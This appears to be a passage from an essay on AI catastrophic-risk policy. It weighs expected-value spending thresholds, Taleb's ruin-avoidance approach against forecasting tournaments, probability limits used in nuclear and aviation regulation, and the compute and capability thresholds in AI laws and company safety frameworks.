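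The Pascal objection applies to unlimited losses and much less to the calculations above. If L is $4,700 trillion, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk is worth $4.7 million, which is a lot of money but doesn't justify reorganising society. The worry about 1% is harder to dismiss, because the conclusion that such a risk justifies spending a large share of GDP is no more reliable than the 1% estimate and the guess about f.

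Their own advice is to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Shulman and Thornley give a good example, about pandemics rather than AI. One estimate puts the cost of COVID to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so cutting their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that and to cut the chance by more, so the case for the measures doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

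Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably raise the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also work well if the risk is high.

The reply is right about what "a range" means. A programme whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe can't be worth its cost if the risk is negligible, so their test rejects every such programme, no matter how cheap it is or how high the risk might be. In practice, the test treats P(doom) as zero. They are stricter with one side because they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable standard for banning the open release of AI models, but a weaker reason to turn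 down a research grant, which restricts nobody.

### Acting without an estimate

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, would leave the probability out of the decision. In a 2022 article on forecasting pandemics, he and his colleagues argued that single forecasts are of little use when the size of an event can vary enormously, because a few extreme cases cause most of the damage. They would look at exposure to ruin, a loss that nobody can recover from, and reduce it early without waiting for a good estimate. They also dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way of assessing extreme risks. Ruin deserves special treatment partly because small risks add up when repeated. A 1% chance of extinction each year becomes a 63% chance over a century.

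Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments never aimed to assess extreme risks, and that the two programmes are compatible. Taleb's group wants to catch every serious danger and will accept many false alarms, while the tournaments try to catch as many events as possible without many false alarms. But Tetlock's group questioned how Taleb's group could justify so many false alarms without tacitly judging how likely the disasters are.

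Under the threshold formula, a government that spends $1 trillion to remove a tenth of the risk is acting as if the risk were above 0.2%, even if nobody has written down a number. An alien invasion could also be ruinous, but almost nobody wants to spend that much on defending against one, and the obvious explanation is that people think it is much less likely.

Taleb's approach still has an advantage when the threshold is very low. A $50 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk is justified if the risk is above about 0.01%, and someone can be confident of that without being able to choose between 1% and 10%. The approach works less well when every option carries a risk to life. In Jones's model, people die at a rate of 1% a year without AI, and a halt would forgo any cures that AI might bring. A rule of avoiding the worst outcome would favour the halt without counting the deaths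 those cures could have prevented.

### Numerical limits in regulation and company policy

Regulators in some older industries set limits on the probability of serious accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation authorities expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check designs against these limits because they have failure records for pumps, valves and engines, and can calculate how often several will fail together.

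AI laws mostly set limits on quantities other than probability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no percentage, so it puts a number on L in the formula but not on p.

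AI companies have also relied mainly on measures other than probability. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie extra safeguards to what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. Under the EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define risk levels by model capabilities and may add probability estimates.

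Capability limits have a practical advantage because a company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, while nobody can test whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. But someone still has to decide which safeguards each capability needs, and how much delay and expense they are worth. A company that delays a release over one dangerous capability but not another has made a rough judgement of p, f and L for each, and outsiders can't easily challenge that judgement unless the company states it.
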